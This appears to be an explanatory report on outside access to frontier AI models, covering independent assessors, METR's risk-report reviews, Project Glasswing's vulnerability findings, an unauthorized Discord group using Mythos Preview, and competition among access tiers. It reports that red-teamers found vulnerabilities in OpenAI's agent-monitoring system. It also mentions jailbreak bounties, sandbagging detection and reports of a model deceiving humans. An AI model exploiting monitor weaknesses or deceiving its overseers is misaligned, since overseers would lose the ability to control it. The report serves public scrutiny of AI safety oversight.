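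OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already published seven principles for outside assessments in September, including time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company broke its own rules, since publishing that doesn't help attackers.

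Critics quickly pointed out that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. thezvi added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that the field doesn't yet have standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

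The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) The objection also applies, though less strongly, to Anthropic, which chose its evaluators and defined what they can't see.

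Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's access to the inside of the models is probably the closest of the four to Level 3, but it may tell the public the least about what it finds.

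A narrow assignment can still produce useful results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had similar success at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks.

Too little time harms an investigation more when the subject is broad. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent two days at OpenAI and then made two more visits, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

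### What deeper access changed in METR's reviews

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) drew on an unredacted version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The most useful of these reviews for judging safeguards appeared on October 20, 2026, and covers the misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

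METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, notes that METR also questioned the report's methodology.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion as METR about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring, one of the main safeguards, too much.

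If the risk is low because the monitoring works, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, a better model could raise it even if Anthropic's safety measures stay the same. A company that cited METR's agreement as support for its safeguards would be misusing the review.

METR published the review only five days after Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so the review probably draws more on the older arrangement, in which METR read private documents and questioned staff, than on anything the embedded team found.

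Two other reviews suggest that evaluators need both the company's documents and evidence of their own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

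In November, METR published a longer investigation of the same subject. It estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models ruled out that explanation. METR's team hadn't expected such a large effect.

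Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, so readers have to take METR's word for that part of the argument.

### Researchers with ordinary accounts

Most safety researchers have no such agreement. They test the same product as everyone else, which gives them less access than Level 1. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards on a released model can hide its real abilities and that usage limits may keep researchers from running enough tests for a reliable result. Researchers also can't start until the company releases the model, and by then any harm may already have begun.

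An ordinary account is still the right tool for finding out what a member of the public can get from a model today.

Research credits pay for more tests of the same kind but don't exempt researchers from the usage policy. A researcher who uses credits to test jailbreaks may still lose their account.

The terms of service add to this risk, since most developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking or competitive use. A rule against using a model's answers to build a competitor is aimed at rival companies, but it could also worry a university group that trains a small model on those answers to study how deception arises. The group would need to ask the developer or a lawyer before starting.

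In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor in which AI companies would make two commitments. The first is a legal promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second is a technical commitment to protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for them or by having someone independent review suspensions.

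The technical commitment is harder to design because a jailbreak researcher and a malicious user may send identical requests. If claiming to do research were enough to avoid a ban, malicious users could make the same claim. Requiring some form of registration before testing would help, but it would bring back part of the vetting that independent researchers want to avoid. A safe harbor also would not turn off any filters.

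In a bug bounty, the company sets a narrower task, such as finding a universal jailbreak of its biology filter, gives participants permission to attempt it, and pays whoever succeeds. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. Such a program helps the company fix its filters, but the public may never learn how many people succeeded.

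Independent researchers have some advantages over embedded evaluators. They don't have to send the company a draft or accept its redactions unless they have signed an agreement to do so, and other people can repeat their tests. Publishing a working jailbreak makes it available to attackers, so a common compromise is to tell the company first and publish the result without the exact prompts.

Outside evaluators can also use white-box methods on open-weight models if they have the computing power. Researchers used such models to develop most of the techniques that embedded evaluators might now apply to closed models. But a method that works on an open model, such as one for detecting sandbagging, may fail on Mythos.

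### The security objection to wider access

Companies have a serious reason to limit access, because an evaluator with deep access can leak valuable or dangerous information. Studying how to bypass a biology filter produces instructions for bypassing it. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several companies may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

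The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, tried to make this objection more precise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It presents a matrix that rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access, which range from simply querying the model to accessing its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on.

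The table lists the seven risks. The examples and controls are illustrations, several of them based on safeguards that Charnock and colleagues describe.

| Risk | Example | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Keep the weights on the developer's servers and give evaluators an interface |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone uses the model's outputs to work out its design or imitate its abilities | Limit and log what evaluators can export |
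| Model manipulation | An evaluator's fine-tuning changes a model that others use | Give evaluators a separate copy |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A method for getting past the filter leaks | Store it securely and publish only after a fix |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator emails a confidential transcript to the wrong person | Require company devices or a document room on site |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals an evaluator's login | Require hardware keys |
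| Access persistence | An evaluator's account still works months after the project | Create accounts that expire automatically |

Any of these could lead to an eighth problem, weaponization, in which someone uses the stolen model or knowledge to cause harm.

In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft could have been much worse if the key had given access to a helpful-only model.

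To address these risks, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles. Evaluators should get only the access and data their task requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an attacker might already be inside. Controls should be stricter when the risk is higher, so an evaluator who only sends prompts wouldn't need the same precautions as one who fine-tunes the model.

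The paper also recommends that developers and evaluators agree on shared names for types of access, develop common security standards, and update both as threats change. Shared names would help readers, because Anthropic's "first tier" and Charnock and colleagues' Level 1 mean different things.

Google, which supported the RUSI project, is one of the companies that would have to grant access. The paper nevertheless argues for more outside evaluation and treats security as a way to make it possible. It covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators and police.

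The new arrangements already use many of these controls. METR's team works on Anthropic's hardware, and METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Transluce's screened team uses devices supplied by OpenAI and has a six-week limit. These measures greatly weaken the security case for refusing deep access altogether. But they also make the evaluators less independent, because a company that supplies the devices can probably see which files they open.

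Security controls also don't resolve disputes over what evaluators can publish. An evaluator who works in a guarded room on a company laptop is unlikely to leak the model's weights, but may still want to publish a finding that the company considers a trade secret. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which parts of a report are confidential. Evaluators can object in public, and Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but none of them can appeal to an outsider with the power to overrule the company.

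## What restricted access has achieved and where it has failed

AI companies argue that giving defenders a powerful model first makes the public safer, because defenders can find flaws in important software and its owners can fix them before attackers have an equally good model. There is strong evidence that defenders find such flaws. However, the fixes have come slowly, at least in open-source software, and the defenders' head start now seems to last months rather than years.

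Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for Claude Mythos Preview.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

When Anthropic launched Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Mythos 5.

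Anthropic concentrated on suppliers because one fix by a supplier can protect everyone who runs its software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist who has never heard of Mythos is also safer after installing the update.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements before they got access to the model.

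The same post says hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for securing open-source software, and in October it moved the existing partners into Specialized Access.

### Finding the flaws

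Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have since fixed both.

Anthropic's second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first overall results on May 22. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

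CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* later reported a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, which partners found between April and July. The partners did the counting themselves, and organizations sorted their findings in different ways. The figure comes from just 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat.

Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. That estimate would be about right if the partners who didn't report had found as many flaws, on average, as those who did. But partners with impressive results may have been more likely to report, and a few companies with huge amounts of code could account for much of the total.

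Outsiders have checked more of Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic engaged six security firms to reproduce the flaws and judge how serious they were. By May, reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated serious. By November, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 findings of all severities.

These rates are impressive, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), they also count duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code.

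Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. In May, reviewers agreed that a finding was high or critical in only 62.4% of the cases they assessed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) reported that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

Results were worse for at least one project that received unchecked findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports straight to open-source maintainers without human review. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, covers 34 published reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had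 not yet assessed the other nine. Results from one project can't establish the scanner's general accuracy, but curl's volunteers still had to read the reports they rejected.

### Getting them fixed

Only a small share of the open-source flaws have led to a patch. Anthropic (2026) publishes the numbers on a dashboard, last updated on November 2.

| Stage | Findings | Who makes the judgment |
|---|---|---|
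| Possible flaws | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 sent without the firms' review | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers, by replying |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the possible flaws Claude had found. The first share is the fairer measure of their response, since they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. The second gives a better idea of the backlog, although some of those findings will turn out to be wrong or trivial.

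Human review is the main bottleneck. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the early pace. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed. The patched share was still about as low in November, although that figure covers flaws of all severities and Anthropic had reported thousands of new ones in the meantime. Anthropic also had still not published some reports of serious flaws that were past the 90-day deadline.

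In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that so few of the flaws had patches, and criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had published a ledger of its findings on the same day as the May results, but the ledger names the affected project only after a flaw's disclosure deadline passes.

VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in that ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave 217 as the number of flaws fixed as a result of the project. But Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date, up 208 from the 421 in Garrity's September post. The ledger may lag behind because it withholds some details until a deadline passes. Anyone who cites either number should say which count it comes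 from.

Neither count covers what the partners fixed in their own software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported more than 9,300 patches and a total of roughly 135,000 flaws found by October. That is about 7%, but it is not the partners' repair rate, since fewer than half of the reports Anthropic received gave the number of patches, often because repairs were still underway.

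Companies can probably fix their own code faster than volunteers can respond to a stranger's report. Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold more widely, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. They didn't have to find a maintainer, prove that the flaw was real and wait for a response. For these customers, a good repair tool may have mattered more than access to the strongest model.

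A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, so a hospital that waits three months to update may be at greater risk once the fix is public.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on its first day. A few members of a private online forum started using the model on April 7 and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where members collected information about unreleased AI models.

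The Next Web reported that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named its other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

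Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but this didn't keep the group out because it got in through a supplier. The group didn't have to pass a review or jailbreak the model. Strict login rules for approved customers would have helped only if they also covered contractors and suppliers' systems.

The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, which probably limited the harm. The incident became public partly because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A criminal or foreign intelligence service that got in the same way would have had every reason to keep it secret.

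### Misuse by approved users and defenders without access

The Discord case isn't an example of an approved partner misusing its own access. Such misuse is hard to measure from outside because often only the AI company and its customer would know about it, and both might prefer to avoid publicity. A journalist or regulator could ask each company how many approved accounts it has suspended, why, and who first noticed the problem.

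Legitimate defenders have also gone without access. Tech Brew (2026) cited reporting that CISA, the US agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, didn't have Mythos Preview while the hobbyists in the Discord group did. The access program is meant to protect critical software, and CISA is one of the main public bodies responsible for that work. The agency may not have asked for access, so it wasn't necessarily refused.

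Some defenders have lost access after getting it. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June to comply with the US government's order, the Glasswing partners lost it along with everyone else. OpenAI's faulty verification of individual Daybreak users probably also cut off some honest researchers.

Measuring how often companies wrongly refuse defenders requires knowing how many applicants they reject and how many of those later prove to be legitimate. Complaints alone are a poor guide, because a rejected criminal can also complain and an honest researcher may switch to another model instead of complaining.

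### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can restrict them after release. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the same gap applies to hacking, open models should have caught up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

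Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, was an early test of this. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes, found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

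In a simulated attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to TechInformed. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for such work in June, had averaged 11. The steps vary in difficulty, so step counts aren't proportional to ability. The testers had turned off the US models' safeguards. An attacker would have to get past those, but K3's users can change or remove its safeguards.

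*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, also found K3 substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than earlier open-weight models. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the test Anthropic later used to compare its access levels.

The public version of a restricted model may help competitors catch up. US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers. If he is right, Anthropic's public release of Fable shortened the head start that its restrictions on Mythos were meant to protect. Training on Fable's answers could explain K3's weaker hacking results, since Fable's filters block most of the answers that would teach another model to attack. But Moonshot could also have got those results by training its own model and giving priority to other skills.

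Anthropic's policy suggests that defenders' head start is shrinking. From January 1, 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. It no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months, because a second model is increasingly likely to find it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Garrity had already found 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them, so early access gained defenders nothing in those cases.

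A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act but exposes users sooner if maintainers don't. Anthropic will agree on longer schedules for some software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

### Removing hacking skills from an open model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Since it couldn't control who used the weights after releasing them, it tried to make the model itself less useful for attacks. The company removed cybersecurity material from the texts it used in the middle stage of training and from its reinforcement learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

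The effect was modest. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as much of the test but still beat its predecessor, as The Indian Express noted in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out much about hacking on its own. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also retrain the model on hacking material.

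Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment would still allow Moonshot to release a model as capable as Mythos Preview once closed models have surpassed it.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, especially those with old software that gets little attention. This is a reasonable objection to the defenders-first argument, because Glasswing chose organizations whose failure would affect millions of people. A small charity running its own outdated system would have to rely on other tools.

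### What attackers are using now

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. The attackers combined penetration-testing software with cheap open models or with access to hosted models that they bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or knocked services offline.

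Resold access is a problem for vetting because the person using the model isn't the one who passed the check. It isn't clear from published descriptions of the report whether any of the resold accounts had looser safeguards. They may well have been ordinary accounts, which would be enough for simple attacks that the filters missed.

Most of these attacks were simple. The tools looked for systems exposed to the internet, tried weak passwords and abused poorly protected connections between programs. They didn't exploit new memory errors, or even known flaws that owners had failed to patch, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Memory errors make up a large share of the flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists. Even if Glasswing fixed every one of them, attackers could still log in with weak passwords.

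The centre's annual report for the year to August 2026 supports this. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote access service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Better code helps with some of these, but multi-factor authentication would probably help many organizations more than a Mythos scan.

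### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to no one. The rise in attacks since September therefore doesn't prove that restricted access failed, because there might have been many more attacks without it. Similarly, Anthropic can't attribute every flaw its partners found to the restriction, since they also got free credits, technical help and a strong reason to look.

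By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 entries in the public CVE catalog to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of those flaws. The low number could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck believes, or that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time.

Mozilla's results are the closest thing to a comparison, but they concern the model's strength rather than who could use it. Firefox 148 and Firefox 150 also have different code, and Mozilla may have spent more time and money on the second search. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are evidence against his claim, but a fair test would require running several models on the same code with the same budget.

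Such a test could also measure the benefit of the head start. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a set of programs and the best public model finds 600 of them. The programs' owners fix 100 of the other 400 before a public model can find them. The head start then accounts for at most 100 fixes, and it prevented harm only where an attacker would otherwise have used one of those 100 flaws.

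## How access tiers affect competition

A company that decides who can use its best model also affects which of its customers do well. Approved customers may get the model earlier, get better results from it, gain permission to build products on it and have some say in the provider's rules. If a model is both dangerous and useful, even a restriction meant only for safety gives approved firms an advantage over competitors without access.

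Access tiers affected competition among security companies first. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview by the time Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Security companies had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed access that only the AI companies could grant. Axios added that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their most dangerous models while keeping those models from attackers. Both companies were considering going public at the time.

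### What the early partners gained

ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, among the first Project Glasswing partners. They could start learning in April what Mythos did well. A competitor that Anthropic left out had to wait until June for Fable, whose filters blocked much of the competitor's work, and until October to apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program. Some security firms joined Glasswing in June, so they waited about two months rather than six.

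Being chosen is also good advertising. Check Point's chief strategy officer called his company "one of a select group of security vendors chosen" for OpenAI's partner program, in a statement in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*. A hospital comparing two vendors may well take selection as a sign of quality.

Some evidence suggests that partners influence the rules. The first Glasswing partners asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic wrote it into their agreements, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share their findings with other companies, governments and the press. Companies outside the program had no say in the original terms, which limited what they could learn about flaws in software they might be using.

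Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, approved of Glasswing's expansion. But in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she questioned whether Anthropic and OpenAI should run such partnerships, since cybersecurity has traditionally relied on partnerships between companies and public bodies.

### Building a security product on Mythos

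Anthropic's rules on external use affect security companies differently depending on what they sell. A company can apply to use Mythos in a service that its own staff run or in a defensive product that customers can't direct, but not yet in a product that customers can prompt.

These rules favor companies with many employees. Suppose a startup builds a tool that runs penetration tests automatically, at a tenth of the price of a human team. The tool is offensive, so the startup can't get Mythos with looser safeguards for it. A large consultancy can use Mythos for the same kind of test because a person operates the model, even though the startup's product might be more useful to a small business that can't afford consultants.

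Anthropic also competes with some of these companies through its own code scanner, Claude Security. The scanner got Mythos 5 on August 21, when Anthropic was still working with partners to build the model into their products. Claude Security customers pay only for tokens, so an independent vendor that pays the same token price would have to charge more to cover its other costs. Competition lawyers call it a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier's prices leave an efficient rival no room for profit. The published prices don't establish that this is happening, because large vendors may negotiate discounts and can use a cheaper model for part of the work.

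The application may worry a company that competes with Anthropic, because Anthropic asks what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. A reviewer needs this information to judge the risk, but it would also be useful to a product manager at Claude Security. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain who inside the company can read the applications.

In Anthropic's favor, Claude Security follows the same rule that Anthropic sets for other vendors' products, which is that customers can't prompt Mythos through them. Anthropic also has a reason to want other vendors to succeed, since it argues that the fastest way to reach hospitals and utilities is to build Mythos into tools they already use.

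### OpenAI's partner program

OpenAI launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Members could initially use GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards in their products and services. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) listed members including consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos. The program's page, now titled *Daybreak Defense Network*, describes two options, product integrations and managed services.

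| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the vendor's staff use the model for clients? | Yes, with separate approval | Yes, as a partner |
| Can the vendor build the model into a product? | For defensive work, with data retention on | Yes, for limited tasks with controlled outputs |
| Can the vendor's customers get direct access through it? | Not yet | No, access stays with the partner |
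| How does a vendor apply? | Application after joining the Cyber Verification Program; about one week | Interest form; OpenAI contacts vendors whose plans fit |
| Does the company have its own security tool? | Claude Security | Codex Security |

OpenAI seems more willing than Anthropic to allow riskier abilities inside a product. Cisco is testing both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in scanners that look for hidden threats in the add-ons AI agents use. Under Anthropic's rules, such a product could have only Defense Access.

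However, Anthropic's process is more predictable. It publishes a target time and tells applicants what to prepare, while OpenAI doesn't guarantee inclusion or a product launch date. Vendors that never hear back from OpenAI miss out on the help from its engineers and the chance to "help shape what comes next" that accepted partners get.

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs, so they could move some work to OpenAI's models if Anthropic changed its terms. A small vendor in only one program has much less bargaining power.

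### Who has a harder time getting access

Access requirements are a greater burden for small firms relative to their size. A bank already runs background checks and manages its employees' laptops, but a five-person firm may have to set up both before it can apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic's evidence rules are also hardest to meet for firms less than a year old, so experienced testers who leave a large company to start their own may lose access for months, while their old employer keeps it.

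Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, and cost limits how much they can use it. On Anthropic's Pro plan, users must buy usage credits on top of their subscription to use Mythos. On the Max and Ultra plans, users can put up to half of their weekly allowance toward Mythos and Fable combined before they have to pay extra or switch models.

A university can apply as an organization, but Anthropic's evidence list for Red Team Access has no category for academic research. A professor who studies how exploits work would have to apply as part of the university's own red team, which may not exist, or accept Defense Access. Academics could then fall behind companies in studying attacks, and companies have less reason to publish what they learn.

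A company's location also affects its access. European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic* reported that earlier talks had covered access for European companies, especially banks. A European bank without Mythos has the same software flaws as an American competitor that is already using the model to scan for them.

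Even an American firm can lose access because of where its staff live. Legion, a startup in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers, employs Canadians who work from Canada. Part of its development team remained cut off after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with checks on nationality. Legion sued the US government and said in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. As the plaintiff, Legion has an incentive to describe the harm as severe, but a startup would plausibly suffer if some of its programmers lost their main tool while competitors kept theirs.

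### Credits and the open-source fund

AI companies have offered several measures that partly answer these complaints. Individuals can get Defense Access, and scientists can get credits.

The largest measure for open-source software is Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which gives Claude credits to organizations that help maintainers secure their projects. The grants fund patching known flaws in widely used software, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and trying designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*), so a volunteer with one small project probably won't get one directly.

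The fund is about a third of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered to Glasswing partners, who included some of the richest companies in the world. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it supplies the computing itself, and they can't pay for maintainers' time. Open-source projects already have thousands of unpatched reports, so grants that pay for finished repairs should help more than grants that pay for more scanning.

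OpenAI founded a similar effort, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits to help projects fix the security flaws found in their code. More than 30 projects had committed to it by June, including Python and curl.

None of these measures helps a small security vendor compete with a large one. Ji also doubts that organizations with few resources will gain much, because many struggle to install patches even when someone else finds the flaw.

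### Customers who are also rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their services to build certain competing products, but Anthropic's ban is broader. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using its services to build any competing product or service, including competing AI models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid using the model's output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions.

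Anthropic's clause, read literally, could cover a coding tool that competes with Claude Code or a scanner that competes with Claude Security. But Anthropic sells to such companies, including the maker of Cursor. Those customers depend on Anthropic choosing not to enforce the clause against them.

In June 2025, Windsurf, another coding tool, lost nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. Windsurf also didn't get direct access to Claude 4 at launch, although Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it, The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

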